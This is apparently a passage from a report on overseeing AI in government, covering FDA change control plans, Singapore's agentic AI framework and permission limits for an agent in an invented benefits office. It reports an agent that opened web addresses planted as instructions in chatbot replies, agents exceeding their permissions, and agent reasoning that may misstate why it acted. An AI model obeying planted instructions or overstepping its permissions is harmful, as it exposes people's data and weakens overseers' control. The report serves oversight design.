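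- The modification protocol covers the data, the retraining, the tests and the release of the update. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

The FDA also recommends a table linking each change to the parts of the protocol that apply to it. Each plan has a version number, which the FDA repeats in its authorisation letter. A device should have only one authorised plan at a time.

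In the webinar's example, an imaging system highlights possible cancers. Its plan lets the manufacturer make detection faster as long as sensitivity (the share of cancers the system finds) and specificity (the share of harmless cases it does not highlight) stay above a set level. The manufacturer retrains the model, which becomes 20% faster and just as accurate, and can release it without a new submission. The manufacturer then wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, but must apply again because the plan does not mention doses.

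A listed change also falls outside the plan if it misses its pass mark or the manufacturer departs from the agreed method. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

At least one company has described a real update made this way. Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease without surgery. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* reports that the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers tested it on patients whose data they had not used in training and checked that it was not meaningfully worse than the previous version for any subgroup they examined.

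Few manufacturers use these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found them for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that public documents covered all the recommended elements for only 72% of the plans. The FDA may have seen the missing elements, but doctors and patients can't see them.

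A second study, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, counted 28 plans among 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. This is hard to reconcile with the first count, because if all 168 devices are among the first study's 794, the other 626 had only 15 plans. The researchers probably used different lists of devices or different ways of recognising a plan. By either count, most manufacturers do without a plan, and Dabek and colleagues could not establish why.

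The method has hardly any track record with generative AI, which most new agents use. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Change plans for benefits and licences

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. It requires a new conformity assessment, a check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, whenever somebody substantially modifies the system. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that changes the supplier defined at the first assessment are exempt, and that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. The exemption will cover benefits systems once the Act's duties start. Suppliers assess those systems themselves, so no outside regulator would judge their plans for changes, whereas the FDA reviews such plans.

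The benefits office could write its own plan for the model that reads replies. The supplier could install a new version if it passed a test on 2,000 old replies that the model had never seen and whose correct answers two caseworkers had agreed on. The test might measure the share of hardship pleas that the model overlooks. If each update is allowed to be one percentage point worse than the last, five updates could raise that share from 2% to 7%. The office should therefore compare every update with the version the secretary approved, as it does with changes to the tolerance. The FDA's impact assessment likewise compares each changed version with the device before any changes.

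A change plan's pass mark needs right answers to measure against, so such a plan works better for reading payslips than for judging, for example, whether somebody is a "fit and proper person" to hold a licence. A test of that kind of judgement would measure only how often the model agrees with the officials who prepared the test.

Even if a new version is as accurate as the old one, its errors may also affect different people. If each version gets 2% of 10,000 replies wrong, both make 200 errors, but not necessarily on the same replies. A public body owes each person a lawful decision, so a good average is not enough. Before installing a new version, the office should run both on the same replies, list every case where the answers differ and have a caseworker read a sample.

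The office would also be approving its own plan, whereas the FDA has no stake in the device, so somebody outside debt operations should set the pass marks and keep the test replies away from the supplier. No plan can cover a change in the law, because nobody knows in advance what the right answers will be under the new law.

### What is known about agents in government

There is very little research on agents in public administration. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 papers about AI in government, drawn from the most cited of each year from 2019 to 2025. None studied an agentic system, and only 11 studied general-purpose models such as large language models. They acknowledge that this method could have missed recent work, because new papers have had less time to collect citations. Still, an official who wants to know how often agents exceed their permissions in a benefits office won't find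 the answer in these papers.

In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) asked whether public bodies are set up to supervise AI agents. They reviewed the literature and interviewed six German officials from six agencies (three federal, two state and one municipal). Well-established oversight generally existed only where the law required it, in areas such as data protection and cybersecurity. Separate units handled these areas, and some could veto a project.

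Project teams went to those units when something new happened, such as a new kind of data, a new feature or a move from prototype to wider use. Oversight was not generally continuous after approval. Relations with compliance staff were often adversarial, and some officials described cutting back a project before showing it to them. Projects went better when the teams running them included compliance experts.

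Schmitz and colleagues conclude that agents will make these weaknesses worse, because they produce too many events for a separate unit to consider one by one. They want the departments that use agents to do more of the supervision, with some central control. This is plausible, but they infer it from how agencies handle existing digital projects. All six officials they interviewed came from a course on AI that the first author coordinated, so they may know more about the subject than most of their colleagues. The proposal also adds work for operational staff, whom the officials described as overloaded and short of digital skills.

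Some governments are deploying AI agents anyway. In May 2026 the United Arab Emirates launched four, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. According to the Dubai Media Office, the aim is to move half of government operations and services to AI within two years. Khaleej Times' *UAE rolls out 4 AI agents to run public services* reports that the tax agent is meant to improve compliance checks and shorten audits, while the customer service agent helps staff respond. News On AIR's *UAE to shift 50% of government services to AI within two years* (2026) adds that agents are to make decisions with minimal human intervention, and that the government will assess federal bodies on how quickly they adopt AI. Such assessments give managers a reason to grant agents broad permissions and cut testing short.

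Singapore has been more cautious. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes how GovTech, the agency that builds digital government services, introduced agents that write code. It began with two in October 2025 and added a third in April 2026. At first only GovTech employees could use them, only on non-critical systems, and without connections to outside tools. Meanwhile GovTech built central logging and a way to connect agents to approved tools, and tested its defences with simulated attacks. It then began to extend access to developers in other agencies, with contractors to follow.

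These agents do not decide anyone's case, but an agent that edits code could change a threshold. The benefits office's software should reject such a change unless it has an approval number, as it would if a programmer had made the change.

Singapore's agencies and Google also tested agents that operate a web browser as a person would. One agent helped people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases it included personal details that the application did not need, sometimes because it treated everything it had been given as required. In a separate test, researchers planted instructions in the replies of a chatbot that an agent was examining, and in some instances the agent opened the web addresses in those instructions. A benefits office would face the same risk, because anyone can put instructions to the software in a letter.

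### Limits on an agent's permissions

Singapore published the first version of its framework for agentic AI in January 2026 (MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*). Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

IMDA distinguishes the actions an agent can take, which depend on its tools and permissions, from its autonomy, which is how far it decides its own steps. An approver can restrict either one. If the benefits office lets an agent plan its own work but only lets it read files, the agent may draw a wrong conclusion but can't cancel or increase a debt.

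IMDA prefers building limits into the system over writing them in a prompt, the text that tells a model what to do. An agent told not to increase anyone's debt may still do so, but the database will block the change if the agent's account has no permission to make it. IMDA also advises giving each agent its own identity, so that the logs show which one acted, and never giving an agent wider permissions than the person who authorises it has.

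For the agent that answers letters, the available limits might work like this:

| Limit | Setting in the invented office | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted tools and data | Only the file of the person who wrote | A planted instruction to open other people's files | Misuse of a permitted tool, such as recording March's pay as April's |
| Spending cap | Cancel at most $500 per person and $10,000 a day | A run of large, mistaken cancellations | Wrong refusals, which cost the office nothing |
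| Reversible actions only | Suspend debts, but never delete records | Permanent loss of data | Errors that nobody notices in time to reverse |
| Referral to a person | A caseworker decides every refusal and every increase | Serious actions that the office foresaw | Actions it did not foresee, and errors the caseworker accepts |
| Logs | Every action, with its inputs and the model version | The cause of an error, once somebody looks | The harm itself, since a log prevents nothing |
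| Fixed model version | The version that passed the office's tests | Unannounced updates | Faults already in that version, and changes in the tools or data around it |

A spending cap has to limit the total per person and per day, as well as the amount of each action. Otherwise the agent could cancel an $800 debt in two steps of $400. Even the daily cap of $10,000 allows 200 mistaken cancellations of $50. Spending caps also protect the office's money but not the recipient's, so the office should separately track the share of requests the agent recommends refusing, and investigate if it rises.

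Whether an action is reversible depends on its effect on the person as well as on the database. IMDA treats sending a message and making a payment as irreversible. In one of its case studies, the company Dayos has an agent that resolves about 60% of internal IT requests by itself because they are minor and the fixes are easy to undo. An engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix for another 30%, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%. A reviewer checks some of the automatic actions every two weeks, which is often enough for password resets but too slow for a recipient who has lost her rent money.

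The office should program the conditions for referral outside the agent, because an agent that misreads a letter may not recognise that the case is unusual. If no caseworker is available, the system should refuse the action by default. The office should also be careful with standing permissions. Tencent's coding agent lets a developer permanently approve a kind of command, such as one that fetches documentation. A later command can begin in the same way and also write an unexpected file, so Tencent added a check that can require approval again.

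A request for approval should be short but include the original evidence. In *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, Hill (2026) argues that assumptions and doubts can be lost as analysis passes to the person who authorises a decision, but does not test this. A caseworker who sees only "payslip supports correction" can't check that claim, so the payslip should be on the same screen. Even then, caseworkers under time pressure may approve whatever the agent proposes.

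10,000 replies a year, at 40 actions each, produce 400,000 log entries, and no one will read them all. The office should have a program search the log for forbidden actions. The office should not rely on the agent's written reasoning to explain an error, because IMDA warns that such reasoning may not faithfully describe why the agent acted.

The office needs the supplier's agreement to keep the model version unchanged. The contract should name the version, require notice before any change and give the office time to test the replacement. Suppliers withdraw old models, so the approval should end no later than the day the supplier withdraws the approved version. The office should also check that it is getting that version, because a model can change while its name in the register stays the same. It could run 300 test replies every night and compare the answers with earlier ones. If an update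 changes one answer in 100, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of the 300 will differ. The office first has to measure how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.

### Forty actions in a row

Small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose that each of the agent's actions has a 99.5% chance of staying within the approved limits, and that the actions are independent, so that one error makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all 40 actions in a task stay within the limits is:

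0.995⁴⁰ = 0.818

About 18% of such tasks therefore contain at least one action outside the limits. The share depends heavily on the length of the task:

| Actions in the task | Tasks with at least one action outside the limits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 40 | 18.2% |
| 100 | 39.4% |

Reducing the share of affected 40-action tasks to 1% would require the agent to exceed its limits no more than about once in 4,000 actions. Access controls that blocked nine out of ten forbidden actions would also help, lowering the rate per action to 0.05% and the share of affected tasks to about 2%.

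Real actions are unlikely to be independent. IMDA warns that a mistake in one step can spread through later ones. For example, if the agent opens the wrong person's file, everything it does next may be wrong too. The effect on the 18% depends on how the 99.5% was measured. If the 99.5% is the chance that an action stays within the limits when all earlier ones have, the 18% still holds, but the affected tasks are worse than the calculation suggests.

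If 99.5% is an average over all actions, including those that follow an earlier mistake, the share of affected tasks could be much lower. A thousand tasks of 40 actions contain 200 actions outside the limits. If each occurs in a different task, they affect 200 tasks, or 20%. If ten occur in each affected task, they affect 20 tasks, or 2%. In the most extreme case, all 200 occur in five tasks. The 18% figure, which assumes that mistakes are independent, is close to the highest share that this average allows.

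An average can also hide which actions are risky. Suppose 39 of the 40 actions only read files and never exceed the limits, while the last one changes a debt and exceeds them 20% of the time. Actions still stay within the limits 99.5% of the time on average (39.8 divided by 40), but one task in five ends with an unauthorised change to somebody's debt. A caseworker should then review that one action, while the other 39 can run uninterrupted.

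The tasks may not be independent of each other either. After a faulty update, the agent could make the same mistake in every reply it handles that day.

The office can avoid the assumption about actions by checking whole tasks. As with single decisions, a checker who finds nothing wrong in 299 random tasks can be 95% confident that fewer than one task in 100 contains an action outside the limits, however the errors cluster within a task. At 40 actions per task, that is almost 12,000 actions. A program should therefore check the limits on money and data, while the checker judges whether the letters and payslips justified what the agent did. She needs a new sample after every model update, because the old sample came from a version the office no longer uses.
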